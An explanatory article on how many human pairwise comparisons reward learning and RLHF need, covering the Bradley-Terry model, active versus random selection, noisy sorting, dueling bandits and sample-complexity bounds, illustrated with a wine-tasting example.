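# How many human comparisons reward learning needs, and how many can be saved by choosing them well

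## What a comparison is and how query efficiency is measured

Reward learning is a part of machine learning in which software infers what people want from their judgments, so that no programmer has to write the goal down as a formula. The usual judgment is a comparison, in which an annotator answers one question by saying which of two options is better. The answer is called a label. An algorithm then uses the labels to fit a reward model, a function that gives every option a score. Developers use the scores to train a robot or a language model towards options that people would prefer. For language models, the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

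A wine merchant could do much the same. Most customers can taste two wines and say which they like more, but few can rank forty wines or score each out of a hundred consistently from one day to the next. With enough of these comparisons, the merchant can give each wine a score and predict which of two wines a customer would choose, even if she has never tasted them side by side. He needs these predictions because forty wines make 780 pairs, too many to taste.

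*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a language-model example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgments on the answers of many language models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that its information might be out of date. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer, and that preference is one label. Writing an exemplary answer from scratch is often much harder than picking the better of two, and for qualities such as tone or politeness there may be no single right answer to write.

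Human labels are the scarce input. A language model can generate thousands of answers overnight, but a person has to read two of them, and perhaps check a fact, to produce one label that records only which is better. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes the cost of human labels as the bottleneck of the method, especially in expert fields and fields with little existing data. Annotators also differ in care and taste, so some of what a project pays for is noise.

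### From reward gaps to labels

The standard account of that noise is the Bradley-Terry model. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, and the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already studied it in the 1920s as a way to score tournaments. It assumes that each option has a true score, written *r*, and that the chance of preferring option A to option B depends only on the reward gap, the difference between their two scores:

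$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\sigma(r_A-r_B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, the S-shaped curve on the right. The formula gives 50% for a reward gap of 0 and 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73%, for a gap of 1. It gives 88% for a gap of 2 and about 98% for a gap of 4, where the annotator picks the worse option roughly once in 55 comparisons. The Elo rating system in chess uses the same curve with a different unit, so a reward gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

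The formula depends only on the gap between two scores. Adding ten to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so no number of labels can determine the absolute level of reward. The fitted gaps also reflect how consistent the annotator is. Several of the methods that Liu and colleagues review multiply the gap by a reliability number for each annotator. At a true gap of 1, an annotator with a reliability of 2 picks the better option 88% of the time, while one with a reliability of 0.5 does so only 62% of the time. The plain model leaves out reliability and treats all annotators as one person with one taste, which is convenient but wrong for a dataset as varied as PRISM.

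Fitting works backwards from labels to scores, usually by maximum likelihood. The algorithm tries a set of scores, computes how probable the labels actually received would be if those scores were true, and adjusts the scores until that probability is as high as it can go. For *n* labels, with *w* for the preferred option and *l* for the rejected one in each comparison, the fitted reward model is

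$$\hat r=\arg\max_r\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(r(w_i)-r(l_i)\big)$$

A term in the sum is close to zero when the preferred option scores much higher than the other, and strongly negative when it scores much lower. Suppose the wine customer prefers A to B in seven tastings out of ten. The fitted gap between their scores is ln(7/3), about 0.85, because the formula returns 70% at that gap. If she also prefers B to C seven times out of ten, the gap between A and C is 1.69, and the model predicts that she will choose A over C 84% of the time, even though she has never compared them. Because the model can infer some preferences from others, a project doesn't need to label every pair. These inferences can also mislead. If she had picked A over B all ten times, the likelihood would keep rising however large the gap became, so practitioners commonly add a penalty on extreme scores. More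 labels reduce the error, at a rate that depends on the number of unknowns in the reward model.

Forty wines need only forty scores, but there are more possible text responses than anyone could list, so the reward model has to compute a score from features of the prompt and the response. Developers usually replace the last layer of a trained language model with a small component that outputs one number. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of the features (4,096 of them in LLaMA 7B, a fairly small model), and fitting the model becomes a logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

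*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO uses the formula above but replaces each response's score with a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the model being trained to its probability under a frozen reference copy. Training raises this quantity for preferred responses relative to rejected ones.

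### Picking comparisons and making new ones

Random selection gives annotators comparisons drawn at random from the candidate pool, the set available at that moment, regardless of what the algorithm has learned. Active selection uses the labels received so far to choose the next comparisons. If those labels already make it nearly certain that the customer prefers A to C, another tasting of A against C will mostly confirm it, so an active rule would choose a different pair. Random selection wastes some tastings on such pairs, but it covers the pool evenly and needs almost no computation.

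The pool can be fixed or can grow. A fixed pool, such as the bottles in a cellar or a file of stored responses, exists in full before the first label comes in, and a selection rule can only choose from it. A growing pool gains new options during labelling, as a merchant might order new bottles based on what the customer has liked. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. In their offline version, every response came from the language model as it was before training. In their online version, the algorithm updated the reward model and the language model after each batch of 64 labels, and the updated language model wrote the next responses. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) attributes offline RLHF's inefficient use of expensive human feedback to this difference, because offline RLHF does not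 adaptively explore the enormous space of possible texts.

Responses are on-policy when they come from the current version of the model being trained. These responses improve as the model does, so labels comparing them stay relevant to what it currently produces. Labels on older responses may concern mistakes it no longer makes.

Generating fresh responses and selecting among them are separate decisions, and pairs can be selected at random whether or not the responses are fresh. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separated the two decisions in its online DPO experiments. In both arms, the current model wrote several responses to each prompt and the program formed pairs from them, so both arms had on-policy data. One arm then drew pairs at random, while the other chose prompts and pairs by scores computed from the model's own probabilities. Both arms used the same number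 of labels.

### Query efficiency and label saving

Query efficiency is the number of labels a method needs to reach a stated result: the fewer, the more efficient. To compare active with random selection, divide one count by the other:

$$\text{label saving}=\frac{\text{labels needed under random selection}}{\text{labels needed under active selection}}\quad\text{for the same result}$$

A saving of 2 means that the selection rule halved the number of labels needed. A saving of 1 means that it made no difference, and a saving below 1 means that it increased the number.

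The figure is easy to misuse. For example, an imaginary team trains a chatbot with active selection and measures how often judges prefer its answers to those of the untrained version. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Result to reach | Baseline | Source of labels | Labels, baseline | Labels, active | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% win rate | Random selection, same pool | People | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1.5 |
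| 70% win rate | Older method, fixed responses | People | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10 |
| 80% win rate | Random selection, same pool | People | 8,000 | 8,000 | 1 |
| 70% win rate | Random selection, same pool | Simulated annotator | 1,500 | 500 | 3 |

The team could truthfully report any of the four ratios. However, the tenfold figure is not a label saving in the sense just defined, because the old and new methods differ in more than how they choose comparisons.

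Real experiments show the same spread. Melikidze and colleagues tested rules for finding pairs with a large difference in quality. Language models trained by DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen this way outperformed models trained on 60,000 randomly chosen pairs, which reduces the number of comparisons by a factor of at least six. Training an equally good reward model took about 40,000 actively chosen pairs, compared with about 60,000 in a full dataset built without active selection, a ratio of about 1.5. The smaller ratio is the relevant one for planning how many comparisons a reward model needs.

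The baseline matters as much for Asghari and colleagues' result. Their best algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF with 200,000. The offline method never generated fresh responses, so the tenfold saving includes the effects of on-policy data and other training changes, along with any benefit from active selection.

The labels in that experiment came not from people but from a simulated annotator, a reward model built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scored both responses, then drew the label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability. Asghari and colleagues made it much larger than the nine-billion-parameter model in training so that its preferences would be more complex than anything the smaller model could represent, as human preferences may be. This helps keep the task from being too easy, but the noise in the labels still followed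 exactly the formula that the learning algorithm assumes, and noise in human labels may not. Melikidze and colleagues used a large language model, Qwen 3 235B, as their judge, and report that it agreed with human annotators on 62.7% of a benchmark's comparisons. People also disagree with one another on such comparisons, so the highest achievable agreement is below 100%. Even so, savings measured with this judge are savings in its labels, and not necessarily in human labels.

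### Labels, responses, computing time and minutes

A method that saves labels may require generating more responses, because active selection needs candidates to choose from. Asghari and colleagues had the model write sixteen responses to a prompt for every pair they sent to the annotator. Melikidze and colleagues had thirty language models answer each prompt and sent two of the answers to the judge.

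The number of training pairs can understate the number of judgments needed to produce them. MaxMin, one of the methods that Melikidze and colleagues compared, pairs the best answer to each prompt with the worst, so it needs the judge's score on all thirty answers. It produces one training pair per prompt, as random selection does, but requires fifteen times as much judging.

Computing time also counts, and it varies greatly with the set-up. On the main dataset of *ActiveUltraFeedback*, generating the responses took an estimated 600 GPU hours (hours of work by one specialised processor) and the judge's scoring another 600, while the active-learning loop itself took 32. A practical project would need less scoring, because the researchers scored every response in advance to try many selection rules on the same data. Oh and colleagues found a much larger overhead from active selection. One cycle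 of acquiring data and updating the model took 8.95 seconds with random selection and 180.93 seconds with active selection, 20.2 times as long, because the active rule required extra passes through the model to generate and score candidates. Whether 172 more seconds on one processor is a lot depends on the price of a label. It probably is if another language model supplies labels for a fraction of a cent each, but it hardly matters if the annotator is a surgeon, provided that the rule saves some labels.

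Counting labels does not measure annotators' time, because some comparisons take much longer than others. The question about the South African president takes a few seconds, while comparing two long legal opinions of nearly the same merit could take an hour. An active rule that favours long or closely matched responses could therefore halve the number of labels but reduce working time by much less. Asghari, Melikidze, Oh and their colleagues all used models as annotators, so their label counts do not convert into hours of human work.

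## Deciding whether to learn one winner, a ranking or a reward function

The number of labels a project needs depends first on its goal. A wine merchant may want to know a customer's favourite of his forty wines, her top five, her ranking of all forty, or a score for each wine that predicts how often she would choose it over any other. Suppose that each wine has its own score and that no feature, such as the grape, helps to predict it. If wines did share predictive features, a label on one would also give information about others, which would change the number of labels needed.

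### Settling a single pair

Every one of these goals involves deciding, from noisy labels, which of two options is better. Suppose the customer picks the better of two wines with probability *p* at each tasting, independently of earlier tastings, and the merchant goes by the majority of *m* tastings. Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, gives

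$$P(\text{majority wrong})\le e^{-2m(p-\frac12)^2}$$

If the merchant accepts a risk of error δ, he can set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for *m*:

$$m=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,(p-\frac12)^2}$$

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. The table gives the result for four values of *p*, with the reward gap that produces each under the Bradley-Terry model.

| Chance of picking the better option | Reward gap | Labels, number fixed in advance | Labels on average, stopping early (at most) |
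|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 14,979 | 3,700 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 150 | 40 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 24 | 6 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 10 | 2.5 |

The number of comparisons needed to identify the better option grows with the inverse square of the distance from 50% of *p*, the probability that a comparison favors that option. Near ties therefore need a very large number of comparisons. Raising the confidence level has a much smaller effect. At *p* = 0.6, 95% confidence takes 150 comparisons, 99% takes 231 and 99.9% takes 346.

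Hoeffding's inequality gives a cautious estimate because it has to hold for every possible distribution. Exact binomial probabilities give a requirement of about 67 labels for *p* = 0.6 and 9 for *p* = 0.75. The last column of the table uses a rule analysed in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023). After each label, the rule updates the probability that the first option is better, and it stops when that probability passes 95% or falls below 5%. This happens when one option leads by 8 labels at *p* = 0.6, or by 3 at *p* = 0.75. The merchant needs to know *p* to set the required lead, but he usually doesn't know it.

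It is also optimistic to assume that the labels are independent. A customer who compares the same two wines 150 times will remember her earlier answers, so a project normally collects repeated labels from different people. The 60% may then mean that six people in ten always prefer A and the other four always prefer B. In that case, the 150 labels are enough to identify the majority preference, but collecting more won't remove the disagreement.

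### Putting a thousand items in order

A thousand items make 499,500 pairs. With perfectly reliable labels, an adaptive sorting algorithm needs only about 10,000 comparisons to put them in order. One such algorithm inserts the items one at a time into a sorted list. It compares each new item with the middle item of the list, discards the half where the new item cannot belong, and repeats this on the other half. Each insertion takes at most ten comparisons.

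Random selection is very inefficient for finding an exact order. Two items next to each other in the true order compare the same way with every other item, so only a direct comparison can show which is better. A random draw must therefore include all 999 neighbouring pairs before the order is certain, which usually requires drawing nearly all 499,500 possible pairs. Choosing comparisons well reduces the number of labels by a factor of about 50, but only when the goal is an exact order and the labels contain no errors.

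Noise raises the cost of both methods. The obvious remedy is to repeat each comparison in the sort and take the majority. With *n* items the number of repeats has to grow with log *n*, because a longer sort has more chances to go wrong, and the total becomes proportional to *n* log² *n*. Uriel Feige and colleagues showed in 1994 that a better algorithm needs only on the order of *n* log *n*, the same growth as without noise. Gu and Xu later found the exact constant for labels that are wrong with a fixed probability *q*:

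$$\left(\frac{1}{I(q)}+\frac{1}{(1-2q)\log_2\frac{1-q}{q}}\right)n\log_2 n,\qquad I(q)=1+q\log_2 q+(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

*I(q)* is the information in one noisy label, measured in bits. The first term is the number of comparisons needed to find each item's place, and the second is the number needed to confirm the order of neighbours. Their algorithm does these two tasks separately. It sorts a small sample of the items, uses noisy binary search to place each remaining item in one of the intervals between them, and then sorts each interval with high confidence. For a thousand items, the formula gives about 23,000 comparisons when 10% of labels are wrong, 65,000 at 25% and 428,000 at 40%. These figures are rough because the formula is exact only in the limit of very long lists.

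Repeating a question is sometimes impossible, for instance when each pair goes to one expert. Braverman and Mossel (2007) studied this case in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, assuming each label is correct with probability at least ½ + γ. No algorithm can then recover the exact order of a long list, since a single noisy label is the only direct evidence about any two neighbours. They instead looked for an order that contradicts the fewest labels, and proved that with high probability every item in it is within a constant multiple of log *n* places of its true position. They also proved that an adaptive algorithm can find such an order with a number of comparisons proportional to *n* log *n*. The constants and the computing time grow quickly as γ shrinks.

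*Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting* (2017) gives an algorithm for comparisons drawn at random. After *N* comparisons, it places each of the *n* items within about *n*²/*N* positions of its true rank, up to logarithmic factors. Under that guarantee, matching Braverman and Mossel's accuracy takes on the order of *n*² comparisons or slightly more. Adaptive sorting therefore keeps its large advantage over random comparisons when answers are noisy, as long as the error rate is the same for every pair.

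### Paying for close neighbours

Assuming the same error rate for every pair describes taste poorly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labels are least reliable for options of nearly equal merit, and a full ranking has to separate these neighbours. Suppose the forty wines have scores spread evenly from 0 to 4. By Hoeffding's inequality, seven tastings are enough to tell the best wine from the worst with 95% confidence. Neighbours are only 0.10 apart, so the customer picks the better one 52.6% of the time and the merchant needs about 2,300 tastings for the same confidence. He needs around 89,000 to compare all 39 neighbouring pairs, and should still expect up to two pairs to be in the wrong order.

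He can't avoid most of this cost by comparing neighbours indirectly, through third wines. Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019), in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking*, proved that, for an algorithm with no advance knowledge of the gaps, the number of comparisons is of the order of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\Delta_i^2}\left(\log\log\frac{1}{\Delta_i}+\log\frac{n}{\delta}\right)$$

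Here Δᵢ is how far the win probability is from 50% when item *i* is compared with its closest rival. Their algorithm attains this order, under mild conditions, if more widely separated items also give more reliable labels. The log log term arises because the gaps are unknown. The lower bound also holds, with a different constant, for an algorithm that can rely on the Bradley-Terry model being true.

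The formula adds a separate term for each item's gap, so it shows where active selection can help. Feige and colleagues' 1994 bound uses the smallest gap in the list for every item. Suppose that, of forty wines, two are so close that one is preferred to the other 51% of the time, while the other 38 have no rival closer than 75%. Leaving out the logarithms, the old bound is 40 × 10,000 = 400,000, while the sum over separate gaps is 2 × 10,000 + 38 × 16 = 20,608, about a nineteenth as much. An adaptive algorithm settles the 38 easy wines quickly and uses its remaining labels on the two difficult ones. In the evenly spaced cellar, every wine has a close neighbour, so none can be settled quickly.

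A merchant who doesn't care about near ties can set a tolerance ε and accept any order in which no wine stands above one that beats it with probability above ½ + ε. Ren and colleagues cite algorithms that need a number of comparisons proportional to (*n*/ε²) log(*n*/δ) to do this, however small the true gaps are. Gorantla and Ahmadian (2024), in *Fair Active Ranking from Pairwise Preferences*, show that the worst-case count grows with the cube of *n* if the tolerance applies to the sum of all the items' errors rather than to the largest one. Each item's error then has to stay near ε/*n*, which multiplies the comparisons per item by *n*².

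Assuming the Bradley-Terry model might save labels, because it lets a learner infer some preferences from others. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) tests this with an algorithm that doesn't assume the model. The algorithm estimates each item's Borda score, which is the probability that the item beats an opponent drawn at random from all the others. In each round, it compares every remaining item with a random opponent and computes a confidence interval for the item's share of wins. It stops testing an item once the interval shows which part of the ranking the item belongs to. The algorithm therefore chooses which items to test, but always draws their opponents at random.

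Heckel and colleagues proved that this simple method is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible, even compared with algorithms that exploit the Bradley-Terry curve. The result requires the preference probabilities to stay away from 0% and 100%. When some labels are almost certain, knowing the curve can save many more comparisons. But for ordinary, noisy preferences, a project that needs only a ranking gains little from assuming the Bradley-Terry model, and risks the model being wrong.

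### Duels for the best option

Finding only the favourite removes most of the near ties, because the merchant doesn't care whether the thirtieth wine is better than the thirty-first. The usual mathematical setting for this goal is the dueling bandit, which Yisong Yue and colleagues introduced in 2009. The name comes from the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. In the ordinary bandit problem a gambler tries several machines and sees what each one pays, whereas in a dueling bandit he sees only which of two did better. The protocol runs as follows:

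1. The algorithm picks two of *K* options, and may pick the same option twice.
2. An annotator, or a user's click, gives one label.
3. The round adds to the regret, which is the average shortfall of the two options against the best one.
4. The algorithm updates its estimates and starts the next round, until it has completed *T* rounds.

If Δ₁ᵢ is the probability that the best option beats option *i*, minus one half, the total regret is

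$$R(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\Delta_{1,i_t}+\Delta_{1,j_t}}{2}$$

Regret is a sensible measure for search engines, where the problem came from. *A Relative Exponential Weighing Algorithm for Adversarial Utility-based Dueling Bandits* (2016) describes how a search engine can mix the results of two ranking methods on one page and count a click as a vote. Real users see those pages, so every poor method in a duel does some harm. Yue and colleagues also defined a weaker regret that counts only the better of the two options, which suits a user who can ignore the worse one.

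They proved that the best achievable regret is of the order of (*K*/Δ) log *T*, where Δ is the margin by which the best option beats its nearest rival. A rough calculation explains the formula. Ruling out an option takes about log *T*/Δ² comparisons, for the same reason as in the one-pair calculation, and each comparison adds about Δ to the regret. The product is log *T*/Δ per option, and there are *K* − 1 options to rule out. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018) describes the two algorithms behind the result. Both hold one candidate, compare it with all the remaining options, and drop an option or replace the candidate when a confidence interval allows it. The cruder version's regret bound has an additional factor of log *K*.

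*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) sets out the strict assumptions the proof needs. The options must have a complete order, and when A is better than B and B is better than C, A must beat C by at least the larger of the other two margins. Real data can break the second assumption. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (Komiyama, Honda and colleagues, 2015) reproduces measurements from six ranking methods in a search engine for scientific papers. The best method beat the second best 55% of the time and the second best beat the fourth 55% of the time, but the best beat the fourth only 54% of the time. All the measured margins are small. The best method's largest win rate was 61%, and settling a 54% preference takes 936 labels by Hoeffding's inequality.

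*Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (2013) introduced an algorithm that needs much weaker assumptions than earlier ones. Komiyama and colleagues report that a revised version achieved regret of order *K* log *T*, assuming only that one option beats every other.

Komiyama and colleagues then worked out exactly how low regret can go. To rule out option *i* by comparing it with a better option *j*, an algorithm that performs well on every problem needs about

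$$\frac{\ln T}{d(\mu_{ij},\frac12)}$$

comparisons, where μᵢⱼ is the probability that *i* beats *j* and *d* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data can distinguish that probability from an even chance. If *i* wins 25% of the time, *d* is 0.131, and 10,000 rounds call for about 70 comparisons. If it wins 40% of the time, *d* is 0.020 and the number is 457. Multiplying each count by its regret and adding up over the options gives a lower bound, and their algorithm's regret matches it, constant included, as *T* grows. The bound stays the same if the algorithm can assume a complete order, so here too additional structure saves nothing in the long run.

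Ruling out a weak option can take fewer comparisons against an opponent other than the strongest one. In an example from the same paper, option 1 beats each of three others 60% of the time, while option 4 beats option 2 90% of the time. Over 10,000 rounds, ruling out option 2 takes about 457 comparisons with option 1 but only 25 with option 4. An algorithm that always compares other options with the current best one would therefore use about eighteen times as many labels as necessary to rule out option 2.

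### When no option beats all the others

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option more than half the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, one always exists unless the top two scores are equal. A real group of annotators may not have one, even if each annotator is consistent. If one third of them rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Options 2, 3 and 4 in Komiyama and colleagues' example form a cycle of this kind, and the example has a Condorcet winner only because it also includes option 1.

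When preferences cycle so that no option beats every other, there is no Condorcet winner, and the regret bounds of algorithms that search for one no longer apply. A project can instead look for the Borda winner, the option most likely to beat a randomly chosen opponent. A Borda winner always exists unless options tie for first, and the algorithm of Heckel and colleagues finds it without assumptions about the preferences.

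The Condorcet winner and the Borda winner can differ even without a cycle. If A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time, A is the Condorcet winner, but its Borda score is 0.51 while B's is 0.695. The Borda score also depends on which options are in the pool, so adding weak answers that B beats easily would raise B's score even if people's opinions of A and B stayed the same. A team with a varied group of annotators should choose between these definitions before collecting labels, because they call for different comparisons.

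### Finding the top few

Regret counts the harm done during learning, but in many projects only the final answer matters, and the goal is to stop as soon as it is reliable. Goldberger and Rudi (2026) study this problem in *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons*. They look for the best *k* of *n* items when each item has a hidden score, as in the Bradley-Terry model. One of their examples is a company that uses a public leaderboard to narrow a long list of language models to a few, which it then tests more carefully.

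A wrong top five must include at least one wine that belongs outside it and omit at least one that belongs inside. With forty wines, the order therefore matters for only 5 × 35 = 175 of the 780 pairs. Goldberger and Rudi treat choosing comparisons as a game between a designer, who divides the labels among all the pairs, and an adversary, who picks whichever of the 175 is easiest to get wrong under that division. When the permitted risk δ is very small, no reliable algorithm can use fewer labels than the designer's best strategy.

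Computing that strategy requires the true scores, so the algorithm learns it during labelling. After each label, it refits the scores by maximum likelihood and checks whether every score vector with a different top *k* fits the data much worse. If so, it stops. Otherwise, it plans to give a larger share of labels to the pairs that are still easy to confuse, then compares the pair furthest below its planned share. Goldberger and Rudi proved that the expected number of labels approaches the theoretical minimum, including the constant factor, as δ goes to zero. They know of no earlier algorithm for comparisons with hidden scores that achieves this, even for *k* = 1.

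The guarantee is less useful than it sounds for an ordinary project, because δ is seldom tiny. In tests with simulated labels and δ at 1%, the algorithm needed fewer labels than three existing methods when the scores were random within a fixed range. When the scores were equally spaced, its label count rose as items were added, while the counts for two of the older methods held steady. Goldberger and Rudi attribute the problem to a stopping test that is too strict at such values of δ. In some cases, even a version that started with the true scores did worse than the older methods. Every method returned the correct top *k* in every run, which suggests that they all collected more labels than a 1% risk of error required.

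### Low regret and badly known scores

Learning a reward function means estimating the score of every option, including the poor ones. Rough estimates can take relatively few comparisons. *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons* (Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues, 2021) cites a result that maximum likelihood can learn the scores of *N* items from on the order of *N* log *N* comparisons. Adaptive sorting needs the same order of comparisons, but here they can all be chosen in advance. This is possible because scores with a margin of error don't have to establish which of two nearly tied items is better. The fiftyfold saving in sorting came entirely from resolving such near ties, so a project that wants a reward function shouldn't expect to save that much.

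The comparisons must still link all the options, directly or through other options. If the wines fell into two groups with no comparison between them, the merchant could add ten points to every wine in one group and fit the data just as well. Goldberger and Rudi's guarantee on the accuracy of the fitted scores depends on the number of labels for the least-compared pair. Their algorithm therefore spreads a share of its comparisons evenly over all pairs. That share falls from 10% at the thousandth label to under 5% at the ten-thousandth.

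A dueling-bandit algorithm, by contrast, stops comparing an option once it has enough evidence that the option isn't the best, because further comparisons with it only add regret. In the forty-wine example, suppose the favourite beats each of the other 39 in 75% of tastings. By Komiyama and colleagues' formula, an optimal algorithm compares each of them with the favourite about 70 times in 10,000 rounds, or some 2,750 comparisons in all. In nearly all the other rounds it pairs the favourite with itself, which is the only choice with no regret but yields no information.

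The true reward gap between the favourite and another wine is 1.10, and seventy labels give an estimate with a 95% margin of error of about ±0.54. Splitting all 10,000 labels equally among the 39 wines would reduce the margin to ±0.28. After a million rounds, the bandit algorithm has made only 106 comparisons per wine and the margin is still ±0.44, whereas an equal split would have reduced it to ±0.03.

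The problem is worse for very poor options. An option that beats the favourite only 5% of the time receives about 19 comparisons in 10,000 rounds and has a 38% chance of losing all of them. If it does, maximum likelihood pushes its score down without limit. The effect of unlucky early labels also tends to last, because an option that starts badly gets fewer chances to recover.

This matters when the scores will be used to train another system, though not to a merchant who wants one good wine to recommend. Early in training, a language model writes many poor responses, and it improves only if the reward model can tell a bad response from a slightly better one. Later, training favours whatever scores highest, including poor responses whose scores are too high because few annotators saw them. Developers who use dueling-bandit rules to pick comparisons for language models therefore have to decide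 whether they want the best response to each prompt or a reward model that is accurate across all responses.

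## Calculating how many randomly chosen comparisons are enough

For a reward model that scores options from their features, the theory gives its most precise results when the reward is a weighted sum of *d* features. For wine, these could be sweetness, acidity, age and price. The merchant then has to learn one weight per feature instead of forty separate scores, and adding more wines to the cellar doesn't increase the number of weights.

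If φ(A) is the list of A's features and θ is the list of weights, the reward gap between A and B is θ·*x*, where *x* = φ(A) − φ(B). The Bradley-Terry model gives the chance of preferring A as σ(θ·*x*). A feature with the same value in both options cancels out, so the label carries no information about its weight.

### How the error shrinks with more labels

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that the weights found by maximum likelihood satisfy, with probability at least 1 − δ,

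$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\;\le\;C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}$$

- θ* is the true list of weights and θ̂ the fitted one.
- *n* is the number of labels, *d* the number of features and δ the permitted risk that the bound fails.
- Σ is a *d*-by-*d* matrix that records how the compared options differ. It is the average of *xx*ᵀ over the *n* comparisons.
- γ is the least information that a label can carry, which depends on the largest possible reward gap.
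- *B* is an upper limit on the length of θ* as a vector.
- λ is a small positive number, multiplied by the identity matrix *I*, that keeps the formula valid when the comparisons leave some combination of features untested. If they test every combination, λ can be zero.
- *C* is a constant that the proof leaves unspecified.

When λ is zero, the square of the left-hand side is the average squared error in the fitted reward gap over the labelled comparisons. The typical error in a gap therefore falls as √(*d*/*n*). Halving the error takes four times as many labels, and doubling the number of features doubles the labels needed for the same error. As with a single pair, extra confidence takes relatively few extra labels, because going from a 5% risk to 0.1% adds only 3.9 to *d*.

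The ratio *d*/*n* comes from the step of the proof that bounds the gradient of the log-likelihood at θ*. This gradient would be zero if the labels matched their true probabilities exactly, but label noise makes each comparison add a random term along its own *x*. These terms are independent and average zero. Zhu and colleagues rescale the features by Σ so that the comparisons vary equally in every direction. Each of the *d* directions then adds at most 1/*n* to the gradient's expected squared length, for a total of at most *d*/*n*. The curvature of the likelihood is at least γ, which limits how far a gradient of this size can move the fitted weights from θ*.

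No other way of fitting the weights can beat this rate. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved the matching lower bound for *d* items with a score each, the case where each item has its own feature. They construct many possible lists of scores, about 10¹²⁹ for 1,000 items, with a squared error of the order of *d*/*n* between any two. An estimator with a much smaller error could identify the true list. That would take about 430 bits of information, but the lists are so similar that all *n* labels together provide at most about 14 bits. Every estimator must therefore have an error of at least the order of *d*/*n* on some of the lists. Zhu and colleagues note that a similar argument applies to general features. Later work could improve only the factors multiplying *d*/*n*, chiefly γ.

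### From a bound to a number

The bound shows how the label count grows, but a planner can't calculate the count from it because *C* is unspecified. A planner can instead estimate the count with a standard large-sample approximation. This approximation is based on a result given by Zhu and colleagues that, as *n* grows, the error in the fitted weights multiplied by √*n* approaches a normal distribution whose covariance is the inverse of the information in one label.

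The approximation concerns log loss, the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability that the reward model gave to the label that the annotator then chose. Even the true reward has some log loss, because labels are noisy. The excess is what the fitted model adds to it. Near the true weights, the excess loss has the shape of a bowl. Its curvature exactly offsets the covariance of the errors, so each of the *d* directions adds 1/(2*n*) on average:

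$$\text{excess log loss}\approx\frac{d}{2n}$$

With 1,000 features and a target excess log loss of 0.01, *n* is 1,000/(2 × 0.01) = 50,000 labels. That excess corresponds to a typical error of about 7 percentage points in the predicted probability for a near tie, or about 0.28 in the reward gap. Predicting 50:50 for every comparison gives a log loss of 0.69 per comparison.

| Features | Excess 0.05 | Excess 0.01 | Excess 0.001 |
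|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| 4,096 | 40,960 | 204,800 | 2,048,000 |

The target fixes the number of labels per feature: ten for 0.05, fifty for 0.01 and five hundred for 0.001.

This rule assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that new comparisons come from the same source as the labelled ones. Real projects meet these conditions only in part. Redundant features don't count towards *d*. The rule also requires many labels per feature. Thomas Cover's 1965 counting theorem implies that, with fewer than two labels per feature, some set of weights will more often than not fit every label perfectly, even if the labels are coin flips. When that happens, maximum likelihood has no finite solution.

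The labels must also be independent. An annotator who ranks four responses produces six pairs but not six independent labels, and in Zhu and colleagues' bound for such data *n* is the number of rankings. Reusing responses also limits what the labels can determine. The differences between *N* responses span at most *N* − 1 directions, so 50,000 labels on pairs drawn from 500 responses cannot determine 1,000 weights. Kadıoğlu and colleagues analyse pairs that share items, for features with a normal distribution. Their guarantee requires the number of distinct items to grow at least in proportion to *d*, and it requires on the order of *dN* log³*N*/ε² random comparisons for an error of ε in the weights. That is far more than *d*/ε², but it is a sufficient number for one simple estimator, and a better one may need fewer.

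### Why one-sided comparisons teach little

The Fisher information in one label measures how much it reveals about the reward gap between two options. It equals *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the annotator prefers the first option. It peaks at 0.25, when the two options have equal rewards. At a gap of 4 it is only about 0.018, because the annotator chooses the higher-reward option 98% of the time and would do so about as often at a gap of 5.

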